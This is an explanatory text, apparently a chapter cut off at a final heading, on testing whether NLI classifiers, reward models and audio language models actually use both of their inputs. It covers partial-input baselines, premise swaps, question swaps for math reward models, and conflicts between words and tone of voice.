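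## Text classifiers that judge one passage against another

Many text classifiers decide how two passages relate, and deleting one passage is a poor test of whether a classifier compares them. Much of the evidence comes from *natural-language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another. The classifier receives a premise, such as "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant", and a hypothesis, such as "He is eating food". It should answer "entailment" if a reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" if the reader would conclude that it is false, and "neutral" otherwise, as in this example.

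SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, contains 570,000 pairs. Its premises come from image captions, and paid workers wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

The correct label for a hypothesis depends on its premise, so a classifier that receives only hypotheses should be right about a third of the time. In 2018 several teams found that such classifiers did far better on SNLI, because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that often revealed the label. For example, Poliak and colleagues (2018) found that "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were common in hypotheses written to contradict a premise.

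Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe how to build a partial-input baseline. The experimenter cuts all but one segment from every training and test example, then trains a new classifier from scratch and tests it on the shortened examples. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI, compared with 88.3% for one that received both sentences.

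A high score from a hypothesis-only baseline shows that the dataset contains cues in the hypothesis, but not that a classifier trained on both sentences relies on them, because that is a different classifier. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the baseline to a student who never sees the relevant passage and has to learn tricks to pass, but who might have learned the task properly with the whole text.

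An experimenter could instead train a classifier on both sentences and delete the premise only during testing. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reject this option in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* because the classifier may only be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input.

### Cues that exist only in the pair

A low baseline score can also mislead. Feng and colleagues modified SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two together gave away the label:

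| Code word in the premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so a classifier can do no better than chance when it receives only one sentence, but with both it can score 100% without understanding any of the original text. Like the capital-cities example, this table has no main effects, only an interaction. So an interaction between two texts doesn't prove that a classifier understands how they are related.

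Real data contain weaker versions of the same thing. Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had been getting wrong. One of those examples had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and adding the noun "camera" changed the classifier's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", the correct label. The most similar training examples were captions of children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses about crying.

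Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person. One could reply that a camera is some evidence of a smile, though weak. Either way, the classifier improved by combining the two segments without reading the premise.

Filtering a dataset against partial-input baselines doesn't remove such patterns. The answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, were selected to fool a group of simple classifiers, including partial-input ones. A stronger classifier that received the full input then solved the dataset easily.

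### Editing the premise by hand

To test whether a full-input classifier uses the premise, Srikanth and Rudinger kept the hypothesis fixed and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, she was walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, she sat on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

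They edited 50 SNLI examples for each of the six possible label changes. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only classifier or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain shortcuts. One researcher made the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers.

The classifier under test was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they had trained on both sentences. If it had ignored the premise, it would have kept giving its original answers, which were now wrong. Its accuracy on the edited examples was as follows:

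| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The classifier clearly used the premise. The word-based classifier got only 16% of the edited examples right, so the edits had not just replaced one giveaway word with another. In another 300 examples, the classifier had to decide whether a new sentence made a hypothesis more or less likely. When Srikanth and Rudinger edited the hypothesis but not the new sentence, accuracy was 75% to 76%.

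They describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when an edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Accuracy averaged 73% over the six kinds of SNLI edit, compared with 91% on ordinary SNLI examples. We can't tell how much of this drop came from misleading cues in the hypothesis, because the experiment had no premises edited without changing the label, which would have shown how much rewriting a premise lowers accuracy by itself.

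Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a full-input classifier might ignore the premise. A further test is needed to establish whether it does.

### Swapping in a random premise

Hand-editing is slow, so Elazar and colleagues automated the test and applied it to ten datasets. For natural-language inference it works like this:

1. Run the classifier on the original pairs and keep those it labels "entailment" or "contradiction".
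2. Replace each premise with one drawn at random from another example.
3. Count how often the label changes, since two unrelated sentences should be neutral.
4. Repeat with five donors per example and average the results.

They call the resulting percentage *attentiveness*. The method also works for other tasks in which an unrelated pair has a predictable answer, such as "not a paraphrase" or "no answer". The table gives the range over the models they trained for each dataset:

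| Dataset | Task | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | Inference | 97.0–100 |
| MNLI | Inference | 46.9–81.8 |
| PAWS | Recognising paraphrases | 78.7–100 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 97.6–99.5 |

On MNLI, the models kept between 18% and 53% of their answers after a swap left the premise unrelated to the hypothesis. Classifiers given only the hypothesis also did well on MNLI, scoring 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common label. But a strong partial-input baseline did not reliably predict that full-input models would ignore the rest of the input. On the reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input baselines beat the most common answer by 32 to 71 points, yet the full-input models changed more than 95% of their answers after a swap.

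Higher accuracy did not reliably mean higher attentiveness either. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 became more accurate when its instructions included worked examples, but its attentiveness on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with nine.

The test depends on random pairs being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swaps per dataset by hand and found that this assumption held in 92% to 100% of cases in the datasets they kept. They dropped SNLI because the assumption held in only 70% of its cases. SNLI's captions often mention "a man" or "a woman", and its annotators treated such mentions as referring to the same person wherever they reasonably could, so two unrelated captions often contradicted each other.

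The swap is also an easy test to pass. Random premises seldom share many words with the hypothesis, so a classifier that only counted shared words would do well. As a remedy, Elazar and colleagues tried adding randomly mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data. The attentiveness of one model, T5-large, rose from 71.5% to 99.7% on MNLI with no loss of accuracy. The model may have learned to compare meanings, or only to detect when two sentences are on different topics. Hand-edited premises like the one about the ox could show which, because they stay on the same topic.

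### Removing, swapping and renumbering the question

The classifiers in these experiments are now several years old, but researchers have recently studied the same issue in reward models. Xu and colleagues, whose deletion and replacement results appeared earlier, argue that when reward models score mathematical solutions, the question being solved has little effect on the score.

Their main evidence is the absolute difference in a reward model's score when part of the input changes. They generated 32 solutions to each problem in four collections of mathematics problems and scored them with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model before and after changing the input. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the second half of the solution often had a larger effect than removing the first half, and removing everything except the final answer had the largest effect.

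They then compared removing the question with two ways of making it conflict with the solution. Pairing solutions with questions from other problems changed the scores more than removing the question did. Keeping the right question but replacing its numbers with random ones changed the scores most, especially on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the reward model still ranked solutions to the same problem in the same order. The order changed least when they removed the question, and more when they removed the first half of the solution or used the wrong question.

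The earlier accuracy figures covered two reward models and came from a best-of-N test, in which the reward model picks one of N solutions (here eight). The table adds two more models and the results for shortened solutions, again as average percentage accuracy. Skywork and Llama are families of reward models. The process model was trained to judge each step of a solution, and the outcome model to judge the whole solution.

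| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solutions | 66.2 | 66.7 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.0 | 65.8 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of each solution removed | 65.5 | 66.2 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of each solution removed | 64.2 | 64.3 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Wrong question | 65.2 | 64.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
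| No reward model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

The Skywork models chose among solutions written by a stronger language model, so they had less room to improve on the baseline. Their differences are often under a point, which is too small to support strong conclusions. On one benchmark, MATH500, Skywork 1.5B did better without the question (86.4%) than with it (84.6%).

### Does the question matter little?

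One version of this conclusion is well supported, that most of the information the four reward models needed to choose a good solution was in the solutions themselves. Without the question, the models kept about 60% to 90% of their improvement over the baseline.

The models used the question, since three of the four lost their entire advantage over the baseline when given the wrong one. Deleting the question lowered the Llama outcome model's performance as much as deleting the first half of every solution.

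The experiments on score changes and rankings also used only Skywork 1.5B, the reward model whose performance dropped least when it was given a wrong question in the best-of-N test. They may therefore understate how much other reward models use the question.

A better explanation is that the models check whether the question and the solution are consistent. That would explain why deleting the question, which creates no conflict, did less damage than supplying a wrong one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this consistency matters, but they treat it as evidence that the models do not really understand the problem.

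Their results don't establish that. A perfect checker given eight solutions and a question from another problem should reject all eight, because they are all wrong answers to that question. If it had to choose one, the choice would be arbitrary, so its accuracy on the original problem would be about the same as for a random pick. Three of the reward models scored close to this, so this result is consistent with either poor or perfect understanding.

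It is harder to explain why changing only the numbers in a question often moved the score further than substituting an unrelated question, which conflicts with the solution in every way. The models may ignore an unrelated question and score the solution alone, much as listeners may discount a face that seems to belong to someone else. Or random numbers may make some questions absurd, such as one about sharing 3 apples among 700 children, and the models may lower the score for that reason. Xu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

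### Crossing prompts and responses on other data

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran several of the conditions that are missing from the mathematics experiments, using general requests to a chatbot instead. They tested six reward models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range over the six, with falls in score measured in standard deviations of the original scores:

| Change to the input | Result |
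|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | Accounts for 1% to 5% of the variation in scores |
| Replace the prompt with a related task | Score falls by 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Replace the prompt with a random one | Score falls by 1.1 to 3.7 |

The rewording serves the same purpose as a same-class swap. Its effect is small, so the other two falls are not just reactions to an edited prompt. The substantial fall for related tasks also shows that the models react to more than large changes of topic.

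Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether some prompts get higher scores regardless of the response. They replaced every response with the same polite promise to do its best to help. The original prompt then outscored all four random prompts about a fifth of the time, as expected by chance, compared with 88% to 99% of the time with the real response. So the prompt affected the score mainly through its match with the response. When they fitted all the crossed scores together, this match had 4 to 18 times as large an effect as the choice of response.

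This is good evidence against the idea that reward models in general ignore prompts. It doesn't settle the dispute about mathematics, where solutions repeat much of the question and a small change in a number makes a right answer wrong. The effect is also fragile, since removing the special marker at the end of the text reduced the penalty for a random prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the models.

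### Splitting a reward into two parts

These results seem at first to conflict with those of Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They measured the *reward gap* between two responses to the same prompt, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's. When they replaced the prompt with random ones, the gaps stayed centred on their original values. They concluded that the gap depends mainly on the responses.

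Both findings can be true, because a wrong prompt may lower the two scores equally. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to two responses written for prompt X:

| | Better response to X | Worse response to X | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt X | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Unrelated prompt Z | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The model takes 4 points off both responses for answering the wrong prompt, so the gap stays at 2. The interaction in this table is zero because both responses match X and neither matches Z. Adding a response written for Z would reveal the model's sensitivity to the match. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski likewise note that tests based on gaps cancel any shift the responses share. It also isn't obvious that the gap should change, since a well-written irrelevant response may still be better than a badly written one.

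Mao and colleagues identify a real weakness in how reward models learn. The usual training method shows the model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and widens the gap between their scores. Most pairs of responses appear with only one prompt, so the model can often widen the gap by learning what good responses look like, without using the prompt. This is compatible with the results of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who trained the same base model in two ways. Pairing responses with random prompts lowered their scores by about 2.0 standard deviations after training on preferences and 2.8 after training on numerical ratings.

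To measure the problem, Mao and colleagues split each reward into two parts:

reward = prompt-related part + prompt-free part

The prompt-free part depends only on the response, while the prompt-related part can depend on both texts. Many splits satisfy this equation, so the method uses a rule to choose one. In the standard model of preferences, the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds of preferring one to the other. The method sets the prompt-free gap so that, after subtracting it, the model gives each response an average probability of one half. This average is over possible prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have produced these responses.

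For example, suppose the gap is 4 with the original prompt and 1 with each of two others, and all three prompts have equal weight. The prompt-free gap is then about 1.84, close to the ordinary mean of 2. Subtracting it leaves gaps of 2.16, −0.84 and −0.84, which correspond to probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.30, and these average one half. The prompt-free gap is much like a main effect of the choice of response, and the remaining gap for each prompt is like an interaction.

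Mao and colleagues then trained reward models mainly on examples with small prompt-free gaps. In one experiment they added an instruction to the prompt to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the preference between two responses accordingly. A model could not get both versions right by looking only at the responses. With these examples added, a model trained in the ordinary way scored 46.4% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. A model trained with the new method scored 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from ordinary training without the added examples. On ordinary data, the new method raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 72% to 82%.

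These gains suggest the split is useful for training, but they don't show that a reward model contains two separate parts. Mao and colleagues name the additive form as their main limitation and do not use the prompt-related part as a score on its own.

### What a causal decomposition measures

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the features of a response that depend on its prompt from incidental ones such as length and flattery. Despite the title, its central measurement is how well a separate program can reconstruct the prompt from the response, not a decomposition of a reward model's score.

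The program works with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, and trained the program to predict a prompt's embedding from features of any of its responses. The features that the four responses share are likely to reflect the prompt, while quirks of style should tend to cancel out. A new response is scored by its reconstruction error, which is low when the prompt can be predicted well from the response. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that prompt and style contribute separately and additively to the response's embedding.

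Lu and colleagues tested the score on 300 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. When another model rewrote the preferred responses to be longer or more flattering, the originals had lower error than the rewrites 87.7% of the time. But the preferred response had lower error than the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The score therefore detects padding and drift but doesn't measure quality. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a response can be on topic and factually wrong, and that a proper refusal of a harmful request can look off topic.

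They then used the score to adjust the training of reward models. A 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. A more relevant test compared a lengthened response that stayed on topic with a long one that had drifted off topic. The ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic response 50.0% of the time and the adjusted one 64.2%. This is direct evidence of greater sensitivity to the topic, though the adjusted model still preferred the off-topic response in more than a third of cases. The test changed only the response, so it does not show how a fixed response's score depends on the prompt.

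### The cells that would settle the mathematics results

Neither kind of decomposition can replace the missing conditions in Xu and colleagues' experiments. At least three rules could explain their results. A reward model might judge the solution alone, check that its numbers match those in the question, or work out whether it solves the problem. A few short problems about buying pens would separate these rules:

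| Question | Solution | Judge the solution alone | Match the numbers | Solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes of 4 pens | 3 × 4 = 12 | accept | accept | accept |
| 5 boxes of 6 pens | 3 × 4 = 12 | accept | reject | reject |
| 5 boxes of 6 pens | 5 × 6 = 30 | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 pens, then 4 more | 3 × 4 = 12 | accept | accept | reject |
| 3 pens, then 4 more | 3 + 4 = 7 | accept | accept | accept |

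Xu and colleagues ran cells like those in the top two rows. The third row would show whether altered numbers lower the score even when the solution fits them. The fourth row is the most important because the arithmetic is correct and the numbers match, but the solution answers a different problem, so a model that accepts it is checking consistency only superficially. The last row checks that the new question doesn't lower the score by itself.

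Another missing condition is the bare final answer without the question. Xu and colleagues tested full solutions with and without the question, but bare answers only with it. Adding this condition would complete a two-by-two design. If the question seems unimportant only because the solution repeats it, removing the question should do much more harm when there is no worked solution.

The experiment would also need some controls:

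- *Reworded questions* would serve as same-class swaps.
- *Several unrelated questions* for each solution would serve as donors. The experimenter should first remove near-duplicates, as *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, does by grouping prompts with similar embeddings and keeping one from each group.
- *A random choice* among the same eight solutions would show whether a reward model with the wrong question still selects anything useful.

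The results should report whether each score rose or fell, separately for correct and incorrect solutions. A model that solves the problem should sharply lower its score for a correct solution when the question changes, but barely change its score for one that was already wrong. Averaging the absolute changes over both kinds of solution hides that difference.

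## Speech models given conflicting words, voices and faces

Most current audio language models connect a speech-processing network to a language model already trained on text. Many researchers suspect that these models respond mainly to words and neglect the sound of the voice, a tendency they call *text dominance*. The term covers two kinds of conflict, and a model may handle one but not the other. Spoken words can conflict with the tone of voice, as when someone says "I am fine" miserably, or a recording can conflict with accompanying text, such as a faulty transcript.

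Three studies show how much depends on the choice of cells. Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, gave a speech recogniser mismatched voices and lips. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, sorted emotional recordings by whether the words and the tone agreed. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured how far words and tone disagreed in existing recordings. None of them ran a full expanded factorial design:

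| | Portillo López | Chen, Guo and colleagues | Jing and Laban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | Voice and lips | Words and tone | Words and tone |
| Each segment alone | Neither | Words; tone only as laughs and sighs | Words only |
| Congruent inputs | One syllable | Yes | Yes, as they occur |
| Incongruent inputs | One pairing | Yes, mostly sarcasm | Yes, as they occur |
| Same material in congruent and incongruent cells | Same voice syllable with two faces | No | No |

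### A McGurk test without lip-reading

AV-HuBERT is a neural network that recognises speech from sound and lip movements together. Portillo López dubbed a "ba" voice onto 25 videos of people saying "ga" and used 25 matching "ba" clips for comparison. He also showed 44 people one conflicting clip each.

| Answer | Network, matching clips | Network, conflicting clips | People, conflicting clips |
|---|---|---|---|
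| "ba" | 24 | 8 | 14 |
| "da" | 1 | 17 | 21 |
| "ga" | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| "pa" | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Changing the face from "ba" to "ga" cut the number of "ba" answers from 24 to 8, so the face clearly affects the network. Portillo López interprets the 17 "da" answers (68% of the total) as fusions of voice and face like those in the human McGurk effect. But "da" and "ga" look much alike on the lips, so the network may classify a "ga" face as "da". It would produce the same results without combining voice and face if it relied only on the lips for those 17 clips and only on the voice for the other 8.

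Showing the network the silent videos would help separate the explanations. Lip-reading alone could explain the "da" answers if the network called the silent videos "da", but not if it called them "ga". On the conflicting clips, the network gave "ga" an average probability of only 8%, which Portillo López takes as a sign that it integrates the face instead of selecting it. But a network that misreads the face would also give "ga" a low probability. The experiment also had no matching "ga" clips, so we don't know whether this network ever answers "ga".

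The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Portillo López emphasises that the network and the people followed the voice at nearly identical rates, 32.0% and 31.8%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 17% to 52% for the network and 20% to 47% for the people. The network's higher rate of "da" answers could be due to chance, because the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +44 percentage points. He also describes the network as more rigid than people, but he is comparing one network with 44 individuals, each of whom might answer just as consistently if tested repeatedly.

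### LISTEN

The benchmark by Chen, Guo and colleagues, called LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. The models receive a transcript, a recording or both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from two models of 2025, with the score for always choosing the most common label:

| Words and tone | Input | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | Most common label |
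|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, varied tone | Transcript | 96.6 | 85.4 | 100 |
| | Recording | 34.9 | 34.0 | 16.9 |
| | Both | 41.7 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| Matching | Transcript | 38.8 | 36.4 | 26.5 |
| | Recording | 37.6 | 36.6 | 26.5 |
| | Both | 40.2 | 38.6 | 26.5 |
| Conflicting | Transcript | 31.8 | 34.0 | 39.0 |
| | Recording | 36.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| | Both | 42.6 | 39.1 | 39.0 |
| Laughs and sighs, no words | Recording | 15.7 | 22.7 | 32.6 |

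Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that audio models rely more on the words than on the voice. The fall from 96.6% to 34.9% in the top rows does not by itself show this, because the correct label changes between those rows. For a transcript of neutral words, the correct label is always "neutral", so a model can score 100% by always giving that answer. For the recording, the correct label is the emotion in the voice. The labels for conflicting items change in a similar way, from the emotion the words express to the one the speaker implies.

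The recordings also contain the words, so comparing a transcript with a recording does not compare words with tone alone. Only the laughs and sighs contain no words, and they differ from speech in many other ways.

Comparing matching with conflicting items is no more reliable. The neutral sentences come from actors reading fixed lines, the matching ones from sources such as podcasts and television, and the conflicting ones from a collection of sarcastic television dialogue. Random guessing would score 6.7% on the matching items and 10% on the conflicting ones. Gemini's similar scores on the two sets therefore don't rule out that conflict hurts its performance.

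The most useful comparison is between a recording alone and the same recording with its transcript, because the correct label stays the same. When the words were neutral, adding the transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 14 points, as expected under text dominance, but raised Gemini's by 7. The wording of the question also varied with the input, which may explain part of either change. On these recordings alone, both models scored about twice the baseline. The words gave no clue to the emotion, so the models must have used the voice to some extent.

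### Measuring disagreement in existing speech

Jing and Laban avoid sorting recordings into matching and conflicting sets by giving each utterance an incongruence score. They describe emotion by three numbers from −1 to 1: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how much in control). The score takes four steps:

1. Look up the words of the transcript in a published list of emotional ratings and average them.
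2. Use a neural network to estimate the same three numbers from the sound.
3. Calculate the straight-line distance between the two results.
4. Fit two bell curves to the distances in the training data, and find the probability that this distance belongs to the curve with the larger average. That probability is the score.

Suppose the words have values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and the voice has −0.1, 0.4 and 0.0. The distance is √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.7. If the two curves are equally common, with averages of 0.4 and 0.9 and standard deviations of 0.2, the score is 0.65.

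Two people judged whether the words and voice conflicted in 180 acted utterances. They agreed only moderately, but the score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with their judgements.

The main regression predicts whether GPT-audio, an OpenAI model, names the wrong emotion:

log-odds of error = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × score + *b*₂ × audio + *b*₃ × score × audio + controls

Here "audio" is 1 if the model receives the recording with the transcript and 0 if it receives only the transcript. The controls include the correct emotion, the length of the utterance, and how typical its words and voice are of an emotion. The score's effect on the log-odds is *b*₁ without the recording and *b*₁ + *b*₃ with it, so *b*₃ is the interaction. The table shows how much the odds of an error are multiplied when the score rises by one standard deviation:

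| Source | Transcript only | Transcript and recording |
|---|---|---|
| Acted sentences (eNTERFACE'05) | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Lines from the series *Friends* (MELD) | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Online opinion videos (CMU-MOSEI) | 1.22 | 1.20 |

An odds ratio of 1.25 would raise an error rate of 10% to about 12%. All three ratios in the right-hand column are statistically significant, and Jing and Laban attribute them to the difficulty of combining two conflicting channels.

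This explanation is convincing only for the acted sentences. A model given only the transcript can't detect a conflict with the voice, so the middle column must reflect something else, such as unusual wording. The difference between the columns is the extra loss in performance from hearing the conflict, and it is small and not significant for *Friends* or the opinion videos.

Jing and Laban also show that the transcript-only results are fragile. They gave the acted transcripts to a text-only model, GPT-5.2, with the same instructions, scores and labels. It was about as accurate as GPT-audio (83.2% against 81.8%), but a higher incongruence score went with more errors in GPT-5.2 (an odds ratio of 1.12) and fewer in GPT-audio (0.78, in a regression fitted to transcripts alone). GPT-5.2's interval includes 1, so the score may be unrelated to its errors. But the two estimates differ by about 2.4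 standard errors if we treat them as independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Using GPT-5.2 for the transcripts and GPT-audio for the recordings would therefore have mixed the effect of adding sound with that of changing the model.

Jing and Laban also compare the audio models with three simple classifiers trained on the six emotion numbers, three for the words and three for the voice. These classifiers were *more* accurate on incongruent utterances. One reason is that sadness and anger made up more than half of the incongruent test utterances, so a classifier trained on these data can learn which emotions usually accompany a large gap between words and voice. Jing and Laban interpret the contrast as a sign that audio models have trouble combining raw speech and text. They acknowledge that the simple classifiers had labelled training examples while the audio models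 had only instructions, which could also explain the difference.

The experiment had no recording-only condition because one of the three models failed to give usable answers when given only the recording. High-scoring utterances may therefore just have voices that are harder to interpret. Neither of the other two models showed a significant effect on *Friends* or the opinion videos. The size of the effect also depends on the analysis. In a simpler regression, counting GPT-audio's unusable answers as errors reduced the odds ratio for the videos from 1.11 to 1.02.

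### Saying every sentence in every tone

Speech synthesisers now make it practical to vary words and tone independently. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) used three synthesisers to generate 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. They told four audio models to judge the tone and ignore the meaning.

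When the sentences named an emotion, one model, Audio Flamingo 3, gave that emotion for 100% of one synthesiser's clips and identified the voice's emotion correctly in 25%. Each sentence occurs in four voices, one of which matches it, so a model that always follows the words will be right about the voice exactly a quarter of the time without guessing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of all four models had an association of 0.65 with the sentence's emotion and 0.08 with the voice's.

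However, the words conveyed emotion more clearly than the voices did. "I'm so happy" is unmistakable, but people identified the emotion in the synthetic voices only 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the synthesiser. The model Qwen2-Audio identified it 21% to 27% of the time even when the sentence was neutral, which is about chance, so its answers to conflicting clips can't show whether it ignores tone or fails to recognise it. The results for Audio Flamingo 3 are better evidence that the words interfere. That model identified the emotion in the voice in about 39% of clips with neutral sentences and 27% of clips whose sentences named an emotion.

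In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) crossed five vocal emotions with positive, neutral and negative sentences. They asked models to name the emotion of the voice and the sentiment of the words separately, so the models did not have to choose between the two. Three open models judged the words correctly 67% to 78% of the time and the voice 36% to 43%. These models rarely reported a conflict. When a happy voice spoke a negative sentence, no model got both answers right more than 13% of the time.

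Training on similar clips raised accuracy on the voice to between 75% and 78% and also raised accuracy on the words, so the original failure was not a fixed limit of these models. But three human listeners, deciding by majority vote, identified only 64.6% of the intended emotions in a sample of 150 clips. Models that outperform people on synthetic speech may have learned to recognise traces the synthesiser leaves in the audio. On recordings from other sources, the same training raised accuracy on the voice by 5.5 and 1.3 points in two models and lowered it by 3.5 points in the third.

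### Contradicting a recording in writing

In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) paired recordings with conflicting transcripts. He changed one detail in each transcript, such as "three cats" to "five cats", and asked the model a question about that detail with two possible answers. He warned the model that the transcript might be wrong and instructed it to answer from the recording. The test covered 57,602 items in eight languages.

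As a control, Billa replaced the recording with an automatic transcript that had the key detail right, so the model had to choose between two texts. He ran this control on two of the four models:

| Model | Correct from the recording alone (%) | Followed the false transcript over the recording (%) | Followed the false transcript over a correct text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2 | 16.6 | 1.6 |
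| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 23.2 | 0.9 |
| Ultravox | 82.2 | 48.8 | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9 | 63.2 | – |

The control shows that the top two models rely less on spoken information than on the same information in writing. Mishearing explains little of this for Gemini, which got only 2.8% of answers wrong from the recording alone. But Gemini still follows the recording in 83% of conflicts, so "dominance" is too strong a word.

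The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. On English and Japanese items, Gemini followed the false transcript 19% of the time with the standard warning, and 3.8% when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. When the prompt told it to transcribe the recording and answer from its own transcription, the rate was 33%, though that instruction may have been confusing because the prompt already contained a text labelled "Transcript". Billa always made the transcript the false source and never told the models to follow it over the recording, so his results can't show whether the models favour text in general or are just bad at excluding a source they have been told to distrust.

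Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEAF*, tested both kinds of conflict. In some clips the spoken words contradicted the sound. In others the words agreed with the sound but a written prompt misdescribed it. The table gives the percentage of answers that correctly described the sound, for three of the seven models:

| Model | Emotion, words conflict | Emotion, prompt conflicts | Speaker's age or gender, words conflict | Speaker's age or gender, prompt conflicts |
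|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7 | 1.3 | 37.9 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0 | 25.9 | 71.1 | 47.8 |
| SALMONN | 9.8 | 1.5 | 72.8 | 7.3 |

Random guessing among the four emotions would score 25%, so the lowest scores mean that something led the models to wrong answers. In contrast, Qwen3-Omni and SALMONN usually identified the speaker's age and gender correctly, even when the words suggested otherwise, but a misleading prompt nearly always made SALMONN answer incorrectly.

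Xiong and colleagues argue that the models detect the sound but don't rely on it. Their evidence is a sensitivity score, which counts how often a judge's verdict on the answer changes between a clip whose words and voice match and one where they conflict. But the verdict can change when the answer doesn't. Suppose a model ignores the voice and answers "sad" whenever the sentence is sad. The verdict is "correct" when the voice is sad and "misled by the text" when it is happy, so the model appears perfectly sensitive to the voice. GPT-4o's audio model had an average sensitivity of 96% on emotion and an accuracy of 0.6%. A valid score would count changes in the answer.

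### Whether the information reaches the model

Other researchers have examined the models' internals to find out whether they fail to register the voice or register it without using it. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, first tested six models on recordings alone. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored below chance on emotion, so they did not count its errors on conflicting inputs as evidence that text had suppressed the sound.

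Banerjee and colleagues then tested Qwen2-Audio on voices paired with false written claims about the speaker's gender. The model's answers followed the claims, even though a simple classifier could identify the speaker's true gender from the model's internal activations with 100% accuracy. The information was therefore present, but the text interfered with its use. When they blocked the model's access to the claim in its middle layers as it wrote a free answer, the share of answers that followed the claim fell from 100% to 38%. In multiple-choice questions, blocking the direct connection between the claim and the answer had no effect, apparently because the claim had already influenced the representation of the question and options.

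Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, also conclude that text suppresses intact information about the sound. They report that copying audio activations from late layers into earlier ones reduces text dominance. Banerjee and colleagues tried this on 300 similar items and found no benefit: 14 answers improved and 12 got worse. They used different synthetic voices with settings tuned to the original voices, so they do not consider this a refutation.

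Some information about vocal emotion does seem to be lost during processing. Chen, Ho and colleagues could identify the emotion about 75% of the time from the early speech-processing network, but only 59% to 67% of the time from the last layer of the language model.

### Which claims of text dominance hold up

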